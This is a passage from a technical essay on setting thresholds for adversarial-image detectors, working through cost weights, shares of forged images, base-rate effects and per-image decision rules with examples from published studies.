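An operator could enter these numbers in the formula of Alkhowaiter and colleagues, though $C_b$ and $C_c$ would be −0.2. Their scheme treats both as positive gains, but the formula works equally well with negative values. Stopping an attack is still far better than letting it through, because the operator avoids losing 20.

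On the 10,000 images of the example, the looser threshold is worth 6,694 and the stricter one 6,631. These totals are easy to interpret because every entry has the same baseline. Accepting every image, which is equivalent to having no detector, is worth 5,200, and flagging every image is worth −2,000. The detector at the looser threshold is worth 1,494 more than no detector, and an operator could compare that gain with the cost of running it.

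If catching a forgery has a real benefit, it belongs in the cell for flagged forgeries. A benefit of 3 would raise that entry to +2.8 and the forged stake to 22.8, and the looser threshold's lead would shrink from 63 to 3. But a flag doesn't reveal whether an image is forged, so the operator can collect the benefit only if someone investigates. That work raises the cost of every flag, because it includes checking flagged images that nobody attacked.

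### Counting the same event twice

An operator can record the harm from a forgery as a loss when the detector accepts it or as a gain when the detector stops it, but doing both counts the harm twice. Suppose the operator starts from the consistent table, which already has a loss of 20 for each accepted forgery, and adds 20 for each one stopped to credit the detector for preventing harm. The forged stake rises from 19.8 to 39.8, though an attack does no more damage than before.

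Missed gains can also be counted twice. A correct label earns 1 if it stands, so withholding it already leaves the operator 1 worse off. Recording the missed gain as a further loss of 1 raises the stake from 1.2 to 2.2.

Doubling all three stakes exactly would not change which threshold scores better, because their ratios would stay the same. Counting every event twice does not double them exactly, because the cost of the fallback still counts only once. Doubling the benefit of correct labels and the harm of both kinds of wrong ones gives stakes of 2.2, 3.8 and 39.8, and the stricter threshold then wins by 67 instead of losing by 63. If the operator double-counts only the harm from forgeries, the stricter threshold wins by 337.

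*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023), a study of automated hate-speech moderation, uses a formula for total value that doubles the differences for every kind of decision. Each accepted decision adds its value minus the value of a rejection, and each rejected decision subtracts the same difference, so moving one decision from accepted to rejected changes the total by twice the difference. Because the doubling is even, it distorts the total but doesn't change the best threshold. With the values in the consistent table, flagging all 10,000 images would score −7,200, although the flags cost only 2,000.

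The published driving weights may count the same crash twice. They assign a gain of 0.5 to stopping an attack and a loss of 0.8 to missing one. If the gain stands for the avoided crash, the loss already counts it. Alkhowaiter and colleagues explain why they consider some outcomes more important than others, but not which event each gain represents.

### Asking for exchange rates

Since only the ratios of the stakes matter, an expert can supply them directly by estimating how many correct labels the operator would withhold to stop one forgery, and how many to stop one ordinary error. With the consistent table, the answers are 16.5 and 1.5. The operator can check them by asking the expert how many ordinary errors are as bad as one forgery. The answer should be 16.5 / 1.5 = 11. If the expert says 50, at least one of the three answers should be reconsidered.

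The wording of the question can affect the answer. An expert asked to compare a false alarm with a missed attack may think only of the nuisance of the fallback, at 0.2, and the damage from the attack, at 20, and answer that the missed attack is 100 times worse. That ratio leaves out the loss of the correct label in a false alarm. A better question would include the full description of a false alarm, in which the system had the right answer but used the fallback instead.

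Exchange rates also make it easier to notice numbers that are too small. Every published weight lies between 0.1 and 0.8, so every stake lies between 0.2 and 1.6, and the ratio between two stakes cannot exceed 8. Under the driving weights, one successful attack on a car counts as much as 3.25 false alarms. Alkhowaiter and colleagues warn of serious accidents, and few people thinking of an accident would choose a number that low. A false alarm can also be dangerous if it makes the car brake suddenly, but in that case the weight of 0.1 for a false alarm looks too low.

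Lammerts and colleagues tried to obtain ratios from ordinary users. They recruited 160 people, 24 of them for a pilot, and showed them a fictional social network's decisions about 40 real tweets, half of them hateful. Some decisions were right, some were wrong, and some left the tweet for a human moderator. Half the participants rated their agreement or disagreement by magnitude estimation, a method from perception research in which people can use numbers as large as they like and give something twice as strong a number twice as high. The other half used a scale with 100 levels. The usual agree-or-disagree scale wouldn't have worked because it ranks responses without measuring the distances between them.

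Magnitude estimation gave significantly more consistent ratings across participants. Participants agreed more about wrong decisions than about right ones, and they minded more when the network treated a harmless post as hateful than when it missed a hateful one. An operator who assumed that a missed detection is always the worse error would have given the larger weight to the wrong error for these users. But the ratings measure how users feel, and the company that runs the network may have other costs, such as moderators' wages. Someone has to decide whose losses the table records before collecting numbers.

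Rough estimates may be enough. If one ordinary error is worth 1.5 false alarms, the two thresholds in the example tie when a missed forgery is worth about 19 false alarms. An expert's estimate could therefore be as wide as 30 to 200 and still settle the choice between them. A range of 10 to 30 would not settle it, but the wrong choice does relatively little harm in that range.

### Losses that depend on the labels

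A single loss for all forged images doesn't reflect which class was mistaken for which. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) gives each pair of classes its own cost, which applies when an attacker alters an image of the first class so that the classifier assigns it to the second. For example, mistaking a malicious program for a harmless one is worse than the reverse. Cost-sensitive learning without attackers was already well established, but earlier work with attackers had covered only simple classifiers such as spam filters.

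Zhang and Evans used the costs to train a neural network, without a detector. Their method is meant to guarantee that no alteration within a set limit can produce a costly mistake. One test on handwritten digits modelled cheque forgery, so only changes to a larger digit counted, and the cost was the square of the difference between the digits. Turning a 1 into a 2 costs 1, and turning it into a 9 costs 64. They added up the costs of all the changes that the guarantee failed to rule out and divided by the number of images. This average was 2.245 for a network trained to resist all changes equally and 0.947 for the network trained with costs, while the error rate on unattacked digits rose slightly, from 3.39% to 3.47%. In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, mistaking a vehicle for an animal cost ten times as much as mistaking it for another vehicle, and training with costs reduced the average from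 4.183 to 3.095.

Those networks and alterations were small. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to larger networks and to medical images, where reading a malignant tumour as benign is much worse than the reverse. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. They prove that the guarantee against costly mistakes alone always covers alterations at least as large as those covered by the guarantee against all mistakes.

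Alkhowaiter and colleagues justify penalising attacks heavily with an example in which a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a red balloon in an ordinary error and for a speed limit sign under attack. The difference in harm depends on which label replaces the correct one, and either kind of error could produce either label. DeepFool moves an input towards the nearest boundary between labels, whether or not the label on the other side is dangerous. The average attack may still do more harm, particularly if the attacker chooses the label, but the size of the difference depends on which labels attackers produce in practice.

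One weight per group has to be an average over such pairs. Suppose that 20 of the 100 forgeries in the example are dangerous and would each cause a loss of 96, while the other 80 would each cause a loss of 1. The average is 20, as in the consistent table. If the detector lets through 30 forgeries in the same proportions, 6 of them are dangerous and the total loss is 600. The loss is 1,360 if 14 of the 30 are dangerous and 220 if only 2 are, but the single weight gives 600 in all three cases.

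The proportions probably shift. For a picture of a stop sign, the random forest in the published scheme is more likely to give a high rank to a speed limit sign than to a balloon, so the detector is more likely to accept the speed limit label. Confusions between road signs, which are the dangerous ones in this example, would then make up a larger share of the forgeries that pass than of all forgeries.

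When an image arrives, its true label is unknown, but the detector can use the label the classifier has returned. Wrongly acting on "speed limit 70" may cause a crash, while wrongly acting on "stop" usually causes a delay. The operator could therefore write a separate table for each returned label, with its own stakes and threshold, without retraining anything. Höppner and colleagues do something similar for payments, where the possible loss is the amount of the payment, which the bank knows before it decides.

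The loss for each returned label is still an average over the true labels of the inputs that received it. Setting a separate loss for each pair of true and returned labels would take many judgements, since 100 classes form 9,900 pairs. Zhang and Evans filled in their larger tables with simple rules, such as the squared difference between digits or the split between vehicles and animals. An operator could likewise sort the returned labels into a few levels of danger and ask an expert for one set of exchange rates per level.

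## How the weights and the share of forged images set the threshold

A stake measures how much one decision matters, but the best threshold also depends on how many images each kind of decision affects. With a looser threshold, the detector accepts more correctly classified, misclassified and forged images. Each additional correctly classified image is a gain, and each additional image of the other two kinds is a loss.

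### The loosening rule

Let $s_c$, $s_m$ and $s_f$ be the stakes for correct, misclassified and forged images, and let $\Delta a$ be the rise in a group's acceptance rate from a stricter threshold to a looser one. The looser threshold is better when

$$s_c\,\pi_c\,\Delta a_c \;>\; s_m\,\pi_m\,\Delta a_m + s_f\,\pi_f\,\Delta a_f$$

The left side is the value of the correct labels that the looser threshold keeps, averaged over all incoming images. The right side is the harm from the wrong labels it lets through. An operator choosing from a list of thresholds should compare all of them, because loosening by one step may not be worthwhile even when loosening by two is.

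With only two groups, the rule can be shown on the ROC curve, as Provost and Fawcett describe in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. All points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope is the stake times the share for harmless cases, divided by the same product for harmful ones. The best threshold is where the curve touches the highest such line. In their example, harmless cases outnumber harmful ones by 5 to 1. If both errors cost the same, the slope is 5, and the best threshold is strict and raises few alarms. If a missed harmful case costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and the best threshold raises many more alarms. The slope and threshold would be the same if both errors cost the same and harmful cases outnumbered harmless ones by 5 to 1.

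The shares and stakes appear in the rule only as products, so halving a group's share has the same effect as halving its stake. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010), in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning*, make this point for two classes, where a single ratio of products determines the best decisions. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) extends it to several groups, including faked recordings, in speaker verification, which checks whether speakers are who they claim to be. The method multiplies each group's share by its stake and rescales the products to sum to 1. These "effective priors" replace the real shares, and every error then has a stake of 1.

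### One detector on two mixes

Consider an invented detector with three settings:

| Fraction accepted | Strict | Medium | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct images | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Misclassified images | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Forged images | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The operator uses the driving stakes of 0.4 for correct images, 0.4 for misclassified ones and 1.3 for forged ones. The first mix of 10,000 images was estimated earlier for the FGSM attack in the published scheme, with 2,653 correct, 2,254 misclassified and 5,093 forged. In the second mix, also of 10,000 images, one in 1,000 is forged, and the rest are correct or misclassified in the same proportions as the test images before any attack. That gives 7,738 correct, 2,252 misclassified and 10 forged.

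A convenient score is 0 if the detector flags every image. It adds the stake for each correct image accepted and subtracts the stake for each wrong label accepted, so higher is better. It ranks the settings exactly as the weighted score of Alkhowaiter and colleagues does, because it is that score with the sign reversed and a constant removed.

| Mix | Flag everything | Strict | Medium | Loose | Accept everything |
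|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half forged (FGSM test) | 0 | 125 | −820 | −2,992 | −6,461 |
| 1 in 1,000 forged | 0 | 1,676 | 2,333 | 2,306 | 2,181 |

The strict setting scores best on the first mix and the medium setting on the second, although the detector and the stakes are the same. Loosening from strict to medium loses 270 on ordinary errors on both mixes. On the first mix, it also gains 318 on correct images and loses 993 on forgeries. On the second, it gains 929 on correct images and loses only 2 on forgeries.

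Forged images have almost no influence on the choice between the medium and loose thresholds. Moving from medium to loose gains 248 on correctly classified images but loses 270 on ordinary errors and 4 on forged images, so medium would score higher even if there were no forged images. If the weight for an ordinary error fell from 0.4 to 0.35, loose would score higher.

For strict to score best on the second mix, the stake for a forged image would have to exceed about 439, which is about 1,100 times the stake for a correct image. An operator who fears a fatal crash might accept that ratio, but weights between 0.1 and 0.8, like the published ones, can't produce it. Within that range, the 10 forged images contribute at most 2.4 to the comparison between strict and medium, while the correct images contribute at least 464. With the driving stakes and the same division of unattacked images, strict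 scores better than medium only when about a quarter of all images are forged.

Changing the mix can change the setting as much as changing the application. For healthcare, attendance and inappropriate content, the selected setting is medium on the first mix and loose on the second. Each is one step looser than the setting for driving on the same mix.

### The test mix as a hidden weight

Someone who adds up weighted counts on a test set is using the test set's shares, whether or not they resemble the shares in practice. The effect is easiest to see in the products of stake and share, rescaled to add up to 100%:

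| Mix | Correct | Misclassified | Forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half forged (FGSM test) | 12.4% | 10.5% | 77.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 forged | 77.2% | 22.5% | 0.3% |

An operator might choose the threshold on the first mix and then run the detector on the second. That choice counts one missed forgery as about 4,800 false alarms, although the driving stakes make it only as bad as 3.25. It also counts an ordinary error as 2.9 false alarms instead of 1. The operator would choose the strict setting, which scores 1,676 in practice, worse than the 2,181 for using no detector.

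Speaker verification has the same problem because it also has three groups: the right person, another person, and a faked voice. One common measure combines the last two groups and finds the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024) point out in *a-DCF* that the result depends on how many recordings of each kind the test set contains. They call this an "implicit (hidden) weighting" and strongly discourage using the measure. Their own cost function multiplies each group's error rate by a cost and a share, and the evaluator chooses the share to suit the application. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020), which developed an earlier cost function of this type, also notes that the shares need not match the test data and typically don't.

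The same correction works for the weighted score of an adversarial-image detector. The operator measures each group's acceptance rate on the test set, then multiplies it by the share of images expected to come from that group in practice. The test set can contain any mix of the groups, as long as each has enough images to give a reliable rate.

For detectors that output a probability, Elkan proves how the probability changes when only the shares change. If $p$ is the probability that an image is forged when a share $b$ of all images are forged, and $p'$ is the probability when the share is $b'$, the result in terms of odds is

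$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

If every image is either correct or forged, then with the driving stakes, flagging an image is better than accepting it when the probability of forgery exceeds 0.4/(0.4 + 1.3), or 23.5%. A detector's probabilities may be accurate on a test set in which half the images are forged. If only one image in 1,000 is forged in practice, an image that this detector rates at 80% has a true probability of about 0.4%, and the operator should accept it. The operator should flag only images that the detector rates above 99.7%.

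Elkan's result assumes that the images within each group stay the same and only their proportions change. The loosening rule needs a similar assumption, because a change in the attack would affect the acceptance rate of forged images as well as their share.

### An almost empty group

If DeepFool succeeds at the rate reported in the published scheme, only about 6 of the 10,000 test images are still correctly labelled. False alarms then do almost no harm, because there are so few correct labels to withhold.

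Under the healthcare weights, the six correct images are worth 6.6. A looser threshold that saved all six would still score worse if it let through 14 more ordinary errors or 17 more forgeries. Under the driving weights, the six images are worth only 2.4. For the invented detector to score better at the medium threshold than at the strict one on this mix, a correct label would need a stake of about 990 instead of 0.4. This helps explain why $k=1$, the strictest setting in the search, scores best under all four sets of weights.

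Even $k=1$ is too loose for this test set. The reported accuracy of 89.84% and the counts derived earlier imply that the detector accepts about 421 ordinary errors and 590 forgeries at that setting. Under the driving weights, it scores about 935 below a detector that flags everything. Under the weights for inappropriate content, which penalise missed forgeries least, it still scores about 260 below. The same calculation for CW and PGD also favours flagging everything in all four applications. Had the search included a setting that flags every image, that setting would have had the best weighted score in all 12 cases.

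Scoring by accuracy leads to the same useless choice, since flagging every image is 99.94% accurate, as calculated earlier. Provost and Fawcett warn that when one class outnumbers the other 999 to 1, always choosing the common class is 99.9% accurate. The common class in their examples is harmless, so the trivial rule is never to raise an alarm. Most images in the DeepFool test are forged, so the trivial rule there is to flag everything.

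Shim and colleagues divide a system's expected cost by that of the better trivial rule, which is either accepting everything or rejecting everything. Dmochowski and colleagues do the same with what they call the "trivial risk". A result above 1 means that the system does worse than a rule that ignores the input. For the invented detector on the mix with one forgery in 1,000, the strict setting gets 1.55 and the medium setting 0.83.

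Using only FGSM, the attack that Alkhowaiter and colleagues prefer, doesn't solve the problem because, on the same reading of the success rates, it still forges about half of the test images, far more than most operators would expect. A better solution is to keep all four attacks and measure the acceptance rates separately from the share of forged images. The network labels 7,746 test images correctly before any attack, which is plenty for measuring how often the detector accepts a correct image. The attacked copies give the rate for forged images. With both rates for every $k$, an operator could calculate the best setting for any expected share of forgeries, but the paper doesn't report these rates.

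### The attack probability at which the best setting changes

Yun and colleagues, whose detector looks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network, do report results at several thresholds. They measure the accuracy of the classifier and detector together, in two parts. The system handles a clean image correctly if the classifier's label is right and the detector accepts it. It handles an attacked image correctly if the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly. If a fraction $p$ of all images are attacked, the overall accuracy is

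$$A=(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}}+p\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

Yun and colleagues set their thresholds by the false-positive rate, the percentage of clean images that the detector flags. The first three columns below show their results for FGSM on CIFAR-10, including those for the classifier alone, and the last two are calculated from them. Two settings tie when the attacked share of all images equals the loss in clean accuracy from the stricter setting, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in attacked accuracy. Moving from 1% to 5% false positives loses 3.24 points on clean images and gains 20.11 on attacked ones, so these settings tie when 3.24/23.35, or about 14%, of all images are attacked.

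| Setting | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Best when this share is attacked | Same, with attack errors weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 92.49% | 25.75% | below 1.6% | below 0.16% |
| 1% false positives | 91.77% | 71.43% | 1.6% to 14% | 0.16% to 1.6% |
| 5% false positives | 88.53% | 91.54% | 14% to 41% | 1.6% to 6.4% |
| 10% false positives | 84.60% | 97.26% | 41% to 76% | 6.4% to 24% |

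If every error counts equally and fewer than 1.6% of images are attacked, the classifier does better without the detector. Weighting attack errors tenfold lowers all the boundaries, so the 5% setting becomes worthwhile when about 1.6% of images are attacked, instead of 14%. When only a small share of images is attacked, a tenfold weight has nearly the same effect as ten times as many attacks.

These boundaries are based on counting a misclassified clean image as a failure whether the detector accepts or flags it, so flagging one doesn't improve the score. Moving from 1% to 5% false positives flags 4 more clean images in every 100 but lowers clean accuracy by 3.24 points, so roughly 0.76 of those 4 images were misclassified. If flagging a misclassified clean image counted as much as accepting a correctly classified one, the 5% setting would become the best when about 11% of images are attacked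 instead of 14%, and the 10% setting at about 33% instead of 41%.

Yun and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a setting when nobody knows how many images are attacked. They prove that overall accuracy is never lower than the product of clean and attacked accuracy, and choose the setting with the highest product. That setting has a 10% false-positive rate and guarantees an overall accuracy of at least 82.28%.

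A simpler and stronger guarantee is that overall accuracy, being an average of the clean and attacked accuracies, can't fall below the lower of the two. That minimum is 88.53% for the 5% setting and 84.60% for the 10% setting. An operator who wants the highest worst-case accuracy should therefore choose 5%, even though choosing by the product gives 10%. If the operator is confident that at most 1% of images are attacked, both methods select the 1% setting from those Yun and colleagues list. Leaving the detector off would be slightly better, with an accuracy of at least 91.8% compared with 91.6%.

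### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of inputs that are attacks is rarely known in practice, but it can be very small. Provost and Fawcett note that ordinary cases commonly outnumber fraudulent ones by about 100 to 1, and that ratios above a million to 1 occur in other applications. When attacks are that rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

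The base-rate fallacy is to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and ignore how rare the event is. If a medical test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) worked out the consequences for systems that detect break-ins to computer networks.

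Axelsson imagines a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about 10 records. The share of records that belong to an intrusion is then 2 in 100,000. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{intrusion}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)q}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of intrusions, $d$ the detection rate and $q$ the false-alarm rate. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless cases, about 66% of alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% are. The detection rate matters much less. If it drops from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate, the proportion of real alarms falls only from 66% to 58%.

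Several of the intrusion detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this network could tolerate. Some newer detectors of adversarial images do much better. *VoteAlign* (2026) reports 27 false alarms per 100,000 normal inputs while catching 99.97% of successful attacks by a version of PGD. If one image in 1,000 is forged, about 79% of the images the detector flags would be forgeries. At Axelsson's share of 2 in 100,000, about 7% would be. Both estimates assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

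An AUC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, so it can't show how that share affects the proportion of interventions that are justified. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. When 0.1% are attacks, only 8.3% are. Getting back to about 47% would require cutting the interference rate tenfold, to 0.1%.

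The mix of harmless cases also affects how many alerts are false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors that look for attackers taking control of AI agents. When 2% of cases are attacks, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of "hard negatives", the ones easiest to mistake for attacks. The share of its alerts that are correct falls from 11.7% when all the harmless cases in the test are ordinary to 3.9% when they are all hard negatives.

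Misclassified images have a similar role for an image detector, although flagging one does some good. On the mix with 10 forgeries in 10,000 images, the invented detector's medium setting flags 774 correct images, 1,126 misclassified ones and 8 forgeries. Only 0.4% of the flagged images would lead an investigator to an attacker, but 59% of the flags are right for an operator who just wants to withhold wrong labels.

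A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In Axelsson's network, the detector with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms and 2 real ones a day. If one missed intrusion does more harm than 50 false alarms, responding to every alarm is better than responding to none. The detector would then satisfy the loosening rule, and many operators would probably accept 50 false alarms for each real one.

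Axelsson objects that a security officer who finds that nearly every alarm is false will start to ignore them, including the real ones. Axelsson had no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

If a person reviews every flag, the harm from one more false alarm depends on how many came before it, because too many flags make the reviews careless. A fixed weight for each false alarm can't represent this, so the operator also needs an estimate of how many flags the reviewer can handle before that happens. A fixed weight is reasonable for a drone that automatically returns to its base when an image is flagged, since the hundredth false alarm does about as much harm as the first.

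Checking fewer images can raise the proportion of interventions that are justified. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks should be more common. If a tenth of all interactions contained all the attacks, checking only those would raise the share of attacks from 0.1% to 1%, and the proportion of justified interventions from 8.3% to 47.6%. A car could similarly check only images whose labels would make it speed up or ignore a stop sign.

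## Ordinary mistakes and attacks under one threshold

The loosening rule compares whole groups of images, but a detector has to decide about one image at a time, without being given its group. At best, it can estimate the probabilities that the image is correctly classified ($p_c$), misclassified ($p_m$) or forged ($p_f$). These probabilities add up to 1.

### The rule for a single image

Flagging an image instead of accepting it loses the correct stake if the label was right. It gains the misclassified stake if the label was an ordinary error, and the forged stake if it was the result of an attack. On average, flagging is better when

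$$s_m\,p_m+s_f\,p_f\;>\;s_c\,p_c$$

The shares of the groups don't appear separately because the probabilities already include them. The driving stakes of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.3 give these decisions for two images:

| | $p_c$ | $p_m$ | $p_f$ | Expected gain from flagging | Expected loss from flagging | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | Accept |
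| Second image | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.28 | Flag |

The right decisions are to accept the first image and flag the second, even though the second is more likely to have the right label. A detector that scores images only by their chance of a wrong label can't do both. If its threshold is high enough to accept the first image, which has a 40% chance of a wrong label, it also accepts the second, which has a 30% chance.

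Suppose 1,000 images of each kind arrive. Flagging everything scores 0, and accepting only the first kind scores 80. A detector with a single threshold on the chance of a wrong label can't accept only the first kind. Accepting both kinds scores −30 and accepting only the second scores −110, so its best choice is to flag all 2,000 images.

Because the probabilities add up to 1, the rule can also be written as

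$$(s_c+s_m)\,p_m+(s_c+s_f)\,p_f\;>\;s_c$$

This form gives one cut-off for images whose only risk is an ordinary error and another for images whose only risk is a forgery.

| Stakes | Flag if the chance of an ordinary error exceeds | Flag if the chance of a forgery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous driving | 50.0% | 23.5% |
| Healthcare | 68.8% | 73.3% |
| Attendance by face recognition | 64.7% | 73.3% |
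| Inappropriate content | 83.3% | 76.9% |
| The earlier consistent table | 40.0% | 5.7% |

If an image could be either misclassified by ordinary mistake or attacked, the cut-off for its total chance of a wrong label lies between the cut-offs for each risk alone. Under the healthcare weights, a single score can therefore lead to the wrong decision only when that chance is between 68.8% and 73.3%. Under the consistent table, where a missed forgery is weighted ten times as heavily as an ordinary error, the range is 5.7% to 40%.

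### When one score is enough

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) argue for a single score that ignores the cause of an error. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that the label is right and that it is wrong. The best score for an image is how common such images are among correctly labelled ones, divided by how common they are among wrongly labelled ones. Among all rules that reject the same fraction of correct labels, rejecting the images with the lowest scores lets through the fewest wrong labels.

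Their result holds whatever mixture of causes produced the errors, but it counts every error equally. The per-image rule agrees with it when $s_m=s_f$, since only the sum $p_m+p_f$ then matters. With the driving stakes, the rule becomes

$$\frac{p_m+3.25\,p_f}{p_c}>1$$

This is still one score with one threshold, but the score now includes the stakes. One of Heng and Soh's methods compares an image's distance from correctly classified training images with its distance from wrongly classified ones. An operator could adapt this method by giving forged examples more weight when estimating how common wrong labels are. The operator would then have to rebuild the score whenever the stakes changed, but with separate estimates of $p_m$ and $p_f$ would only have to combine them differently.

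Some newer work also handles both kinds of error with one decision. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) trains one monitor on failures caused by rotated, shifted and noisy images, then adds FGSM and PGD attacks. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) trains a classifier to abstain, aiming to minimise the error rate on the attacked images it accepts while still accepting a set fraction of them. This error rate weights every accepted wrong label equally, so an operator for whom some errors are more harmful than others would need to change the objective.

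### The theorem for out-of-distribution images

Researchers derived a version of the per-image rule for out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the classifier's classes, such as a handwritten digit given to an animal classifier. Any label the classifier gives such an image is wrong, as is the label it gives a successful forgery.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, set a cost $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting an ordinary image, $\varepsilon_2$ for labelling an outlier and $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting one. They prove that the best rule accepts an image $x$ when

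$$r(x)+(\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1$$

The *conditional risk* $r(x)$ is the expected loss from the classifier's label if the image $x$ is ordinary. The likelihood ratio $g(x)$ is the density of $x$ among outliers divided by its density among ordinary images, and $\pi$ is the share of outliers. The best score is a linear combination of $r(x)$, which accounts for ordinary errors, and $g(x)$, which accounts for outliers.

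The per-image rule takes the same form after division by $p_c+p_m$, the probability that the image is not forged:

$$\frac{p_m}{p_c+p_m}+\frac{s_f}{s_c+s_m}\cdot\frac{p_f}{p_c+p_m}\;>\;\frac{s_c}{s_c+s_m}$$

The first term is the conditional risk when an ordinary error has a weight of 1. With the driving stakes, the detector multiplies the odds of forgery by 1.625 and flags the image if the total exceeds 0.5. The first image in the example scores 0.40 and the second 0.70.

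Franc and colleagues illustrate the theorem with artificial data in which the outliers cluster at the centre of one class, where the classifier is usually right. They require each method to accept at least 70% of ordinary images and at most 20% of outliers. With the likelihood ratio alone, 15.7% of the accepted ordinary images have wrong labels. Combining it with the conditional risk reduces this to 13.3%. The conditional risk alone can't meet the requirement, because it gives the outliers good scores.

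The same algebra applies to successful forgeries, but $g(x)$ is harder to interpret because the theorem assumes that outliers come from a fixed distribution. An attacker can change methods, which changes $g(x)$, and can look for images that the current rule accepts. The rule is then best only against the attacks for which the operator estimated $g(x)$.

The second quantity is hard to learn even for ordinary outliers. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) prove in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from ordinary images alone. Their solution also uses an unlabelled mixture of ordinary images and outliers. An operator could collect such a mixture from live traffic, but it would contain only the attacks in use at the time.

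Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, score each clean image by its most harmful alteration within a set limit, so they don't need to assume a distribution of attacks. Accepting a wrong label costs 1, and rejecting costs an amount that stays the same or falls as the alteration grows. They reason that a classifier should be able to handle small alterations, but that rejection may be the best available outcome for large ones.

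Their loss also covers an attacker who wants the image to be flagged. A slightly altered speed limit sign could make a car's system reject the image and require a person to step in. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues examined an earlier method that rejected only 1.82% of clean images and scored well on the usual measures. But for 99.30% of test images, it rejected at least one version altered by no more than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit in that test. The worst-case loss captures this weakness, but it is calculated as if every image were under attack, so it can't replace $p_f$ for an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless.

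### One stability score for both kinds of error

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) proposed a single score for detecting both ordinary mistakes and attacks. The score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the classifier's class probabilities differ between an image and its mirror image. The difference tends to be smaller when the classifier's label is correct.

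The score detects attacks much better than ordinary errors. Against untargeted CW attacks by someone unaware of the detector, it reached an AUC of 0.936 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, 0.976 on a version of that classifier fine-tuned with an adversarial loss, and 0.966 on ImageNet.

| Score for ordinary errors | STL-10 (ten classes of photographs) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own confidence | 0.806 / 0.813 | 0.834 / 0.842 | 0.842 |
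| Divergence score | 0.814 / 0.801 | 0.835 / 0.825 | 0.852 |
| Small trained network | 0.846 / 0.868 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.875 |

For detecting ordinary errors, the divergence score is no clear improvement on the classifier's own confidence. Bahat and colleagues therefore trained a small network to detect these errors from the classifier's outputs on several altered copies of the image. They considered using the divergence score to remove attacks and then applying the network, but warned that an attacker might fool the network into rejecting correctly classified images.

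An attacker who knew about the divergence score could also evade it. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, targeted attacks on ImageNet evaded the basic version every time. After Bahat and colleagues focused the score on the most likely classes, 53% still evaded it, though with changes large enough for a person to see.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score that measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the image, such as a two-degree rotation or a little blur. In every family of models they tested, the score was worse than the classifier's confidence at detecting ordinary errors on clean images. On networks with only the last layer retrained, its AUC was 0.057 lower, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

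On images attacked with PGD, the order reversed. The stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. A value below 0.5 means the classifier tended to be more confident about attacked images than clean ones. Kalita and Singh recommend confidence for ordinary errors, and stability checks only where something is known to distort confidence. Computing both scores makes sense for a detector that must catch both ordinary errors and attacks.

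A single score also fixes the order in which a stricter threshold flags images. In the ImageNet results of Bahat and colleagues, attacked images generally had the highest divergence, ordinary errors came next, and correct images had the lowest. That order suits driving, where a missed attack weighs more than an ordinary error. It suits the published healthcare weights less well, because they make the ordinary error slightly worse, and moving the threshold can't reverse the order.

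### Combining separate estimates

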